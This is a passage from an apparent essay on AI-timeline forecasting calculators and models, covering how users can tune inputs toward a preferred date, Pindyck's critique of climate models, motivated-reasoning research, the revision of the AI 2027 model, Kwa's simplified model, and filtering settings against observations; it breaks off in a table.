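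But the doubling time that a date requires is itself a claim about the world, and evidence can count against it. A doubling time of 2.8 months is easy enough to defend, because it falls between the 2 months from the Anthropic staff surveys and the corrected figure of 3.5 months. Defending 28 months is much harder. The calculator assumes a constant doubling time, so it can also run backwards, and at 28 months it gives an uplift of 1.5 in April 2024 and 1.25 in December 2021. Few people think that AI was making programmers 25% faster a year before ChatGPT came out. Someone who expects AC in ten years more likely thinks that growth will slow down. The calculator has no setting for a slowdown, but using it has at least shown them that they need to argue for one.

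With a doubling time of 5 months, no plausible value of either of the other two inputs gives the ten-year date of 2036. Uplift today would have to be about 1.000001, or uplift at AC about 17 million. If a reader keeps uplift today between 1.2 and 4, the doubling time between 3.5 and 5 months, and uplift at AC between 20 and 32, the calculator's dates run from May 2027 to August 2029, which still leaves plenty of room for tuning.

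### Kokotajlo's 2023 exercise

When takeoffspeeds.com opened in 2023, Kokotajlo commented on the announcement, urging everyone to spend ten minutes with it. He suggested that readers go through the five to ten most important variables, set each one they had an opinion about to the value they believed, and see what each change did. He also suggested that they work backwards, by trying to make the model match their intuitions about timelines and takeoff and seeing how hard that was.

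Kokotajlo then worked backwards himself. Almost two years earlier, he had written a story of the next five years based on his median timeline at the time. He listed three changes to the playground's best-guess preset that would make it fit the story, and marked two of them as optional.

| Setting | Default | Kokotajlo's value | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training requirement (FLOP) | 1e36 | 3e29 | The median he had in mind when he wrote the story |
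| Software returns (optional) | 1.25 | 2.5 | More consistent with the measurements |
| Effective FLOP gap (optional) | 1e4 | 1e2 | A lower requirement probably means a smaller gap |

In the resulting run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the singularity, meaning runaway growth in AI abilities, came in mid-2028. These results were close enough to Kokotajlo's expectations that he tentatively adopted them as part of the story.

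The training requirement is the most influential of these inputs and the least independent of the answer. Kokotajlo had based the story on 3e29 in Cotra's framework, so putting the same number into a descendant of that framework was likely to return a similar date. The match shows that his story and his number are consistent, but it gives no new reason to believe the number, which is about three million times lower than Davidson's. But Kokotajlo had settled on 3e29 before the playground existed, so he can't have chosen it to make the playground produce 2028.

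A reply to his comment shows how little evidence constrained this input. Its author argued that developers might have to train many failed AGIs, perhaps a million, before finding a design that works. A million failures would raise 3e29 to 3e35, most of the way back to Davidson's default. Strictly, the parameter covers a single training run, so the compute used in a search belongs elsewhere in the model. The same reader added that finding a working design might not be this difficult. When one speculative argument can move an input by a factor of a million, people can find a respectable argument for almost any value.

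The change to software returns is different because Kokotajlo recommended it to everyone, whatever they thought of his story. It shortens the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from Davidson's 30 months to 15, which is within the measured range of 12 to 24. Kokotajlo told readers to look up Davidson's justification for the lower figure and decide whether it convinced them. They could do that without knowing or caring what date the model would produce. Algorithms have since advanced faster than Davidson expected.

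The narrower gap can also be justified without the story. Davidson paired a requirement of 1e33 with a gap of 1e3, and extending that pattern to a requirement of 3e29 gives a gap slightly below 1e2. If Kokotajlo had left the gap at 1e4, AI could have automated 20% of cognitive tasks at 3e25 FLOP, only ten times the largest known training run of mid-2022. Narrowing the gap also delays AGI, so someone who only wanted the earliest possible singularity would not have changed that slider.

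Kokotajlo reported only one result and didn't mention any runs that missed. We can't tell whether the training requirement alone would have given 2026, 2028 or 2032, so we can't tell how hard it was to match the target, which the exercise was supposed to show. The two optional changes make this worse because they allow four versions of the run, and a person free to choose among four results can pick the one closest to the target instead of having to accept the first.

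The automation percentages are a better test than the date, because the inputs were tuned to match the date and the percentages are additional predictions that resulted. By Davidson's formula, automating 32% of research tasks multiplies research output by 1.5 to 3.2. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labor in 2026 was 1.7, which falls inside that range. This test is lenient because the range is wide and the estimate is rough, but the default settings would probably have failed it. In Davidson's Monte Carlo report, the median year in which AI can automate even 6% of cognitive tasks is 2036.

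As of late 2026, mid-2028 looks like a much better forecast than the default date in the 2040s. So a forecaster who tunes a model toward an answer can still be right, but the tuned run contributed little to the forecast because the forecaster already held that view.

### How much the agreement of three methods shows

When Kokotajlo and his coauthors chose inputs for the AI Futures Model three years later, they tried to avoid tuning by not looking at the results first, except for Lifland with the simple uplift model. They also disclosed the risk of bias in their August 2026 post, which few forecasters do. The precaution makes the similar dates from coding uplift, time horizon and revenue more convincing, but it works better for some methods than for others. Going from an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20 takes about four doublings, so anyone who enters a doubling time of 5 months knows roughly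 what date will result, even without meaning to work it out. The revenue method's result is harder to anticipate because it depends on benchmark scores and the growth of effective compute.

The forecasters also adjusted the raw data in two of the three methods, both times toward a later date. The surveys' doubling time would have given AC in less than nine months instead of Kokotajlo's 21. Lowering the yearly revenue growth factor from ten to between five and seven lengthens the wait for any given revenue by 18% to 43%, if growth is steady. The forecasters gave sensible reasons for each adjustment, but the data didn't determine how big the adjustments should be. A forecaster who feels that AC is about a year and a half away will probably consider an adjustment big enough once the growth rate fits that feeling.

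If three methods have equally large and independent errors, their average has a typical error 42% smaller than each method alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same people chose all the inputs and the methods share most of a model, the improvement is only 7%. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but it is surely well above zero.

Kokotajlo's response to the agreement was about the right size. He became slightly more confident and moved his forecast one month earlier. The shift came from a fourth comparison, between real progress and the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AC would arrive in mid-2027. He added that 60% would give early 2028, which he called another interesting convergence. But the group's own assessment was 70% to 90%, so the later date depends on a speed below its range, and a convergence is easy to find if either date counts as one.

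Different people could choose the inputs for different methods, ideally people who disagree about the date. They could also publish the values before anyone runs the model. Neither step would take much work compared with building the model.

Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August post, left his inputs alone when the model's result seemed too confident to him, and more forecasters could do the same. His inputs gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80% in his all-things-considered forecast and listed his reasons. If he had instead widened a few input ranges until the model produced the lower figures, readers would have seen the same final numbers without knowing that he disagreed with the original result. Because he adjusted the output, readers can see how much of his forecast comes from the model and how much comes from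 his own judgment.

### Pindyck's case against climate models

Economists were arguing about tuning a decade before the first AI playground opened. Integrated assessment models combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars caused by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argued that a modeler can use these models to get "almost any result one desires".

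His main example is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. In the simplest version,

R = δ + η × g

In the formula R = δ + ηg, R is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. δ (delta) is how much less the future counts because it is later, and η is the same parameter that GATE uses for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. William Nordhaus chose 1.5% for δ and 2 for η to try to match market data. With growth of 2% a year, R is 5.5%. Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero and set η to 1, which gives an R of 2% with the same growth. Damage of $1,000 that occurs 100 years from now is worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

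Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Stern's results were consistent with more than $200. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) attributes most of the difference to the discount rate, even though the two economists used different models. Pindyck wrote that once somebody has chosen the rate, the model is "almost a distraction". A US government working group used 3% for its central estimate and got $33. Its members all found that rate acceptable but never claimed it was correct.

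Pindyck was just as critical of the equations for economic damage. Modelers choose an arbitrary curve and set its parameters so that moderate warming costs a few percent of output. Some support those numbers by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but Pindyck pointed out that the IPCC got them from a survey of the same kind of model. The choice of curve has little effect at moderate temperatures but a large effect at higher ones. If two modelers both tune their curves so that 4°C of warming costs 4% of output, 8°C costs about 14% in a model where damage rises with the square of temperature and 25% in one where it rises with the cube.

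He also rejected the usual remedy, a Monte Carlo simulation, because someone still has to choose the input distributions. In earlier work he had found that three plausible distributions with the same mean and variance gave very different values for avoiding warming. The same problem applies to takeoffspeeds.com, where all 10,000 runs draw from ranges that Davidson chose, so a reader who distrusts his best guesses has little reason to trust his ranges more.

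In defense of the models, Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* points out that the assumptions are stated openly, and that the working group published results for a range of discount rates so that people could see how sensitive the answer was. The article suggests that Pindyck was "overselling the overselling". Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, argued that research would narrow the range of defensible inputs, especially for damage. They also thought that Pindyck's alternative, a panel of experts, would be less transparent and harder to replicate, and that institutions would balance its members by opinion rather than expertise. They proposed limiting the modelers' freedom by requiring several peer-reviewed models, a fixed schedule for revisions and regular outside review.

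Five years later, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) provided a good test of whether better evidence would help. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, they rebuilt every component of such a model from recent research and got $185 a ton. They also traced the increase from the $44 given by Nordhaus's model. Newer climate and population projections, with a discount rate of 3%, raised the estimate to $59, new damage estimates raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. About three quarters of the increase therefore came from the discount rate, the input Pindyck had complained about most. Even in the rebuilt model, moving the rate from 3% to 1.5% changed the answer from $80 to $308.

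This result partly supports both sides. The range is still wide, as Pindyck would expect. But Rennert and colleagues chose 2% because of recent research on interest rates and a survey of economists, and anyone who prefers another rate can look up the corresponding price. This leaves modelers with less freedom than "almost any result" suggests.

Pindyck showed that modelers can get the answer they want, but not that they do. Nordhaus and Stern each had a serious argument for their discount rate, and Pindyck gave no evidence that either of them chose the rate to get a particular carbon price. His own proposal would also allow tuning. He would ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes, for example a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. An expert who wants a high carbon price can raise those probabilities as easily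 as a modeler can lower a discount rate. But everyone would notice, which is also the best argument for the three-input uplift calculator over a model with 33 parameters.

Among AI playgrounds, the critique applies most directly to GATE, because its planner's β and η are partly ethical choices that no measurement can settle. Most inputs to the other playgrounds are matters of fact that researchers can investigate, such as how fast algorithms improve. AI forecasts can also be checked much sooner. Davidson's default date looked wrong after only about three years, while the worst climate damage in Nordhaus's and Stern's models is many decades away.

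In a later essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck called the models valuable for analysis and teaching, as long as nobody oversells them to policymakers.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Psychologists have tested whether people judge evidence differently when they like its conclusion. The best-known experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), used 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half of them in favor. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. On a quality scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive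 and opponents more opposed, although they had all read the same evidence.

Only part of this has held up. A 2014 online replication with 118 people found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points in the quality ratings, much like the original. But the claim that mixed evidence pushes people further apart depends on asking them how much their opinions have changed. Experimenters who measured opinions before and after found no such effect. The original experiment also had no control group. When the replication team randomly varied which evidence people saw, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. People seem to be biased judges of a study's quality, but a result they dislike can still change their minds.

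A later line of research is more worrying for playgrounds, whose users tend to be good with numbers. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked people to interpret a small table of results that is easy to misread. In a similar example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The right comparison is between proportions, and crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without.

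When Kahan and colleagues presented numbers as results from a test of a skin-rash treatment, people who were better with numbers interpreted them more accurately. When they presented the same numbers as a study of gun control, answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. They favored the explanation that people use their skill selectively, to reach the conclusion that suits their side. If so, the readers who understand a playground best would also be the best at tuning its inputs to produce the forecast they already believe.

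This finding has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced it, six that didn't and three with mixed results. They then tested 2,355 Americans on five political issues, using a survey panel that one of the original authors had accepted as representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the bias was clear among the less numerate half and close to zero among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, though the difference could be chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also reports less lopsided judgments among more numerate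 people, but its result on whether numeracy changes the influence of their own attitudes is inconclusive.

So there is good evidence that people favor welcome conclusions, and little evidence that skill with numbers makes this worse. The size of the effect on a playground is unknown. Participants in these experiments interpreted data that somebody else had fixed, and there was a right answer. A playground user chooses the data, has no right answer to check against, and can try again a second later, which leaves more room for bias. On the other hand, most visitors probably care less about the date of AGI than Americans care about gun control, though forecasters who have already published a date have the most at stake.

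The most likely bias on a playground is one the reader wouldn't notice. Suppose someone expects AC in the late 2030s, tries the uplift calculator and gets May 2028. They recheck the inputs, realize that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and lower today's uplift from 2 to 1.2. The date moves to May 2029. Then they remember that Lifland and Greenblatt think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest, so they lengthen the doubling time. Each correction is defensible, but the reader would have checked nothing if the calculator had first given 2038. They also never look for reasons to move the date earlier, such as METR's warning that its own figures of 1.04 to 1.2 are probably too low.

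### When working backwards is informative

Working backwards from an answer is a normal way to use a model. Investors do it when they ask how fast a company would have to grow to justify its share price. They then ask whether they believe that growth rate, rather than treating it as a forecast.

The same attitude works on a playground, and writing down acceptable values first helps a lot. Suppose a reader decides in advance that the doubling time is between 3 and 8 months, then finds that reaching AC in ten years requires 28 months. They must either give up the date or argue that the growth rate will change, which means disagreeing with the calculator's equation. A reader who solves for the doubling time first will probably find a reason to think 28 months is possible.

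A user can learn more from failing to reach an answer than from reaching it. Seth Benzell could not get ordinary growth out of GATE, which showed that his disagreement with Epoch AI was about the permitted ranges or the equations, so adjusting the sliders further would not settle it. Kokotajlo's match would have been more convincing if he had also reported results that didn't match, such as the date he got with the default software returns.

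Solving for each input in turn also shows which belief an answer depends on. Nobody can defend an uplift of 17 million at AC, so a person who wants a ten-year forecast from the calculator has to defend a slow doubling time and can ignore the other two inputs.

Two people who expect AC at different times can use the inverted formula to find an observation that would distinguish their forecasts. If both accept Kokotajlo's other values, the one who expects AC in 12 months should expect uplift to rise from 2 to about 5.4 within six months, and the one who expects it in ten years should expect a rise to about 2.2. Surveys of engineers measure the level of uplift poorly, but a survey that exaggerates the added part by the same factor each time still gives the right doubling time. Asking the same engineers the same question twice, six months apart, would probably show which forecast was closer.

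## What the sliders cannot change

Sliders can produce only the forecasts that a playground's equations allow. If an equation is wrong or missing, the forecast can be off by years even when every slider is set to a sensible value. The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project's revision of its own timelines model. The group published the model behind *AI 2027* in April 2025, replaced it with the AI Futures Model in December, and estimated how far each change had moved the forecast date.

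### Five years from one revision

The old model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). A superhuman coder does as much work as a leading company's whole coding staff would if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The simpler of the model's two versions had three steps:

1. Extend METR's time-horizon trend to the length that a superhuman coder needs.
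2. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast.
3. Shorten the total, because AI speeds up research along the way.

With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 and the AI Futures Model gave December 2031 for the same milestone. The table shows how the AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference. The old model had public code but no sliders, so the last column is a judgment about what a reader could have found with them.

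| Change | Delay | Could sliders have found it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New estimates for existing parameters | about 1 year | Yes |
| Weaker effect of early automation | about 2 years | No |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year | Only if the page showed those growth rates |
| Computing power for experiments as an input | about 1 year | No |

More than half of the delay caused by new estimates came from METR's data, which showed that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old medians predicted. Anyone with a slider for the doubling time could have entered this slower trend.

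Early automation has a weaker effect in the new model for two reasons, both in the equations. One is diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the productivity of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new one, software gets harder to improve as it gets better, so the extra speed wears off. Suppose β, which sets how quickly software gets harder to improve, is 0.5, and software efficiency would otherwise triple every year. The doubling then makes the company's software at most four times as efficient as it would have been, a lead of about 15 months. In the old model the lead would grow by a year every year, an assumption the developers hadn't realized they were making.

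The other cause is the speedup the old model gave to AIs on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. He meant to interpolate the part above 1, as the coding-uplift calculator does, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the full speedup instead and gave 3.06. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median forecast by nine months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The bug explains only half of the difference between the old and new models' intermediate speedups, because even the method Lifland intended was more optimistic than the new model.

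A reader who thought early automation was too strong could have lowered the final speedup from 8.5 to 3.2, which makes the faulty code produce the intended speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. The forecast date would have moved later, but the bug would have remained, and the reader would have entered a speedup for superhuman coders that they didn't believe.

A physicist who writes as titotal exposed the bug by calculating what the model's equations implied about the past, and published the results in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The equations implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the speedup from AI at 3% to 30%. They also implied that early AI tools had slowed research down.

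The old model counted only labor as an input to software progress, so no setting could have added the missing input, computing power for experiments. If a company had ten times the researchers, the model predicted the same software progress with or without extra chips. Users could have found one of the five years by moving sliders, or two if the page had included growth rates for computing power and staff. This split is approximate and would probably be different if the developers had made the changes in another order, since a slowdown in chip supply matters more when the forecast already runs into the 2030s.

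Random draws didn't reveal the problem either. The old model's Monte Carlo simulation gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, lowered this to about 30% and moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland had allowed for errors like these outside the model, and his all-things-considered median was 2030.

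Correcting a model's equations doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. In November 2026, the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027. If it does, the original model's date of January 2027 may be closer than the corrected model's date of December 2031. The largest correction weakened the effect of early automation, which then proved stronger than the forecasters had expected.

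### Different curves through the same points

titotal also objected to the curve that the old model used for time horizons. In its faster-than-exponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 10% was the same in every simulation, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point. Going from a time horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's old threshold of ten years takes about 37 months, before counting any help from AI research. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes about 45 months. On an exponential trend, starting that much lower would add more than 13 years.

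The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. By that logic, an AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon should have a doubling time of about 16 years. This is a reasonable defense of the curve, but a page with separate sliders for the two inputs would let readers change one without adjusting the other.

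Different curves can fit the past about equally well and still give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, which then covered 11 AI systems. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and grew faster than exponentially, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Sliders that adjust the first curve's parameters cannot turn it into the second.

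To make the point more broadly, titotal drew six curves, each with an argument for trusting some of the data more than the rest, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the two thresholds that the *AI 2027* forecasters used for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Time horizon of 1.5 months | Time horizon of 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
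| Old model, faster-than-exponential version | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Sliders for the doubling time and for how much easier each doubling gets would cover four of these rows, but not gradual acceleration or the S-curve. A reader who expected progress to stall would therefore have to choose a very slow trend instead.

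The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit and wrote that this part of the critique would have fit on its own blog. It relies mainly on conceptual arguments for its choice of curve. One is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

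Lifland tested the curve against his own intuitions. Without looking at what his answers implied, he estimated how much harder it is to extend a time horizon from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, then compared weeks with years in the same way. The first comparison implied a value of about 0.93 for g, the parameter that determines how much easier each doubling gets, and the second implied about 0.7. The equation uses a single value of g for the whole trend, so even Lifland, the model's main author, couldn't enter his own view. He tried other equations, found none that fit better and was comparably simple, and kept the old one with a median of 0.92 for g.

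### Readers who reject the framework

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast for persuading only people who already accepted its premises. The most important premise is that AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. Someone who doubts this gets little from a careful estimate of how long each stage would take. The blogger also worried that other readers would see pages of impressive numbers and feel unable to argue, although the document wasn't really written to convince them.

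Lifland sympathized with much of this. He wrote to nostalgebraist that the group hadn't prioritized addressing skeptics with detailed reasons for their views, and that rejecting a whole framework was legitimate. He felt much the same about GATE. But he denied that the model assumed a software-driven explosion. Many simulations didn't contain one, and the 90th percentile for superintelligence was after 2100. Readers could enter their own best guesses and get a probability below 50%.

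He was right that the inputs could prevent an explosion, but the equations still limited which other outcomes a skeptic could produce. One parameter in the old takeoff model determined whether each doubling of research speed took less time than the last, and on median settings each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The developers had estimated that parameter crudely, from a guess about how long one stage would take human researchers. The model also held the company's computing power constant, so progress tended either to explode or to fizzle out, and a skeptic who expected chips to drive steady progress could not enter that view.

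Because the AI Futures Model lets computing power grow, it gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. When improvements in research taste are the only driver, no setting can make a doubling take less than half as long as the previous one. The AI Futures Project thinks the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff in under ten years because it leaves out automated chip production.

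Daniel Kokotajlo questions another result of the model, that early automation of coding tends to come with a fast takeoff. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are more explosive than the old model's median settings, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo suspects that late automation might instead bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

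titotal had a more general complaint, that people were basing life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor validation behind it. titotal advised plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer another model. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform legal work, even if they never put a number on it. "Extreme uncertainty" also needs numbers to be useful. An equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years calls for different plans than a modest chance in the next five.

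A forum reader disagreed that any model is better than none and gave the example of Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on government debt. Politicians cited it to support austerity before other economists found that its spreadsheet had left five of 20 countries out of an average.

The history of the *AI 2027* model supports both sides. Two outsiders found mistakes in its equations and code, which they could check in a way that nobody can check an intuition. But almost a million people visited the site in its first few weeks, before the outsiders' critique appeared, and very few of them would have checked the code.

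### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's simpler model, published by METR in February 2026, tests how much of the AI Futures Model's structure its conclusions need. Kwa removed the time horizon and research taste, and kept two main equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v determines how quickly further gains turn into automation. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labor and computing power, and β has the same role as in the AI Futures Model.

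As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, which is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. The tasks AI does are never a bottleneck, because Kwa assumes that AI does them much faster than people would.

| Parameter | Kwa's value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
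| Labor's part of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slows from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032 (the note gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). A hand calculation comes close. With the middle values for today's automation and for 1/v, effective compute has to rise about two-million-fold to reach 99%. It now grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that rate the rise would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. In the full calculation, automation speeds up software progress, while diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power hold it back.

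With middle values, α is about 0.2, so raising automation from today's level to 99% multiplies research output by only about 2.4 at a given level of computing power. Kwa's date is therefore mostly an extrapolation of current growth, plus a guess about how effective compute turns into automated work. This is consistent with his sensitivity analysis, in which only β and 1/v have a large effect. Raising β to 0.9 still gives a median of 2034, and the date falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow.

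Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay the date: time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates everything, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Kwa's model also assumes that unlimited computing power produces unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labor, which makes the date earlier. Lifland considers that assumption implausible. Kwa answered that the ratio of labor to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period, so the assumption hardly affects the results.

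In the AI Futures Model, this last choice is a setting for how well labor and computing power replace each other. Its median is −0.15, and Kwa's equation corresponds to 0, which is within the plausible range.

Kwa's model also rules out some forecasts. As long as computing power keeps growing, AI eventually does 99% of research tasks under every setting of the eight parameters. A reader who thinks AI will never do more than 80% of them can only delay the date when it reaches 99%.

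### Is agreement between models evidence?

Kwa judged the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His date is similar to Lifland's all-things-considered median for AC of mid-2032, given two months earlier.

The agreement depends on which version of the AI Futures Model Kwa compares with his own. When he removed faster-than-exponential growth from it by setting g to 1, AC moved to 2049. His own model also excludes such growth, yet it reaches 99% automation in 2032. Some of the 17-year gap comes from the different milestones, since automating the last 1% of research could take years. Most of the rest probably comes from how each model represents the requirements for automation. The AI Futures Model extended a trend to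 a time horizon of many years, while Kwa guessed the rate of automation directly. So the conclusion holds if a reader simplifies the model as Kwa did, but not if they change only the slider he distrusts most.

The two models also aren't independent. METR's note describes its parameter values as educated guesses, taken partly from other timelines models. The METR model's path for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and both models use the same law for software progress and an S-shaped automation curve. Their similar results therefore suggest that research taste and time horizons aren't essential to a date in the early 2030s. The results add very little support for the parts the models share, such as the assumption that today's growth in effective compute will continue for several more years.

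The same caution applies to all the models descended from Cotra's report, including the AI Futures Project's, which borrow many choices from Davidson's. If these models all forecast advanced AI in the early 2030s, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

A calculation that shares fewer assumptions with the model would be a stronger check on its forecast, even if it were cruder. The AI Futures Project describes one that needs no research equation, so a mistake in the law of software progress couldn't affect its result. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The weakness of this extrapolation is that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually leveled off.

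### Making the equations visible

Switches are the easiest way to show what an equation does. In the second version of the *AI 2027* timelines model, turning off AI's help with research moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder about four years later. A reader who saw that would know which assumption to investigate. But designers can only build switches for mechanisms they have thought of. The old model did not include experiment compute, so nobody could have switched it on. The checkboxes on the AI Futures Model site can also only remove parts of the model, not add them.

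Alternative modules go further, because each replaces one explanation with another. The two versions of the old model were an early attempt at this. The second version started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimated when AI would match the best human experts. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it, because each forecaster had entered a date by hand. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed those dates, and clarified the write-up.

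The developers had also reported that the curve's upper limit made little difference, but they tried only limits from 1.75 to 2.25. These were all above the expert level of 1.5, so every test assumed that AI would pass it. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never have reached expert level. The AI Futures Project defended guessing the limit because the scores so far couldn't determine it. Guessing was fair, but testing a narrow range made an important assumption look harmless. An alternative module helps only if it includes an answer that the designers think is wrong.

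Open code lets critics find what the designers missed. The old model was only about 300 lines long, and the project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections. The critique still took about two months to appear. A model's published code also doesn't cover everything that readers see. The best-known time-horizon graph from *AI 2027* came from a separate, simplified calculation, and its curve contained a different bug, which the developers found only later. GATE's code is private, which makes it much harder for critics to check.

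Running rival models on the same inputs would show how much of their disagreement comes from the inputs and how much from the equations. The AI Futures Project has done something close to this twice, with opposite results. Newer data moved the date in Davidson's model from about 2040 to about 2030, so outdated inputs explained most of the gap between it and later forecasts. When the *AI 2027* model was revised, new parameter estimates explained only about one year of the five-year change in its forecast.

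On a single page, readers could enter the growth of computing power, the growth of software efficiency and today's coding uplift once, then see the results of several models side by side. The designers would first have to agree on a milestone, because AC, 99% automation of research and Davidson's AGI are different events. They would also have to include at least one model in which progress can stall, or readers might mistake agreement among similar equations for a settled answer.

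## Using data to narrow the settings

A forecasting model usually also calculates present values, which researchers can measure. Filtering starts from a Monte Carlo simulation and discards the settings of any run whose results don't match an observation. The forecast is the spread of dates among the remaining runs. Someone still has to choose the input ranges and the observation, but the surviving settings aren't picked by hand, so it is harder to steer them toward a favorite date.

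Mathematically, this is conditioning a probability distribution on an observation:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here θ stands for one complete setting of all the inputs, and y for the observation. p(θ) is the probability of drawing that setting, and p(y | θ) is the probability of the observation if the setting is right. The simplest filter counts p(y | θ) as 1 if a run matches within some tolerance and 0 if it doesn't. p(y) is then the share of all runs that match, and the forecast is a matter of counting:

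P(date before t | y) = matching runs with a date before t / all matching runs

### Nine settings and one survey

The coding-uplift calculator is simple enough that a forecaster can filter its settings by hand. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster is sure that the Automated Coder (AC) requires an uplift of 20. The forecaster thinks the current uplift is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 3 and, independently, that the doubling time is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 10 months. This gives nine equally likely settings.

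| Uplift in August | Doubling time (months) | Uplift five months later | Months from August to AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.7 | 52 |
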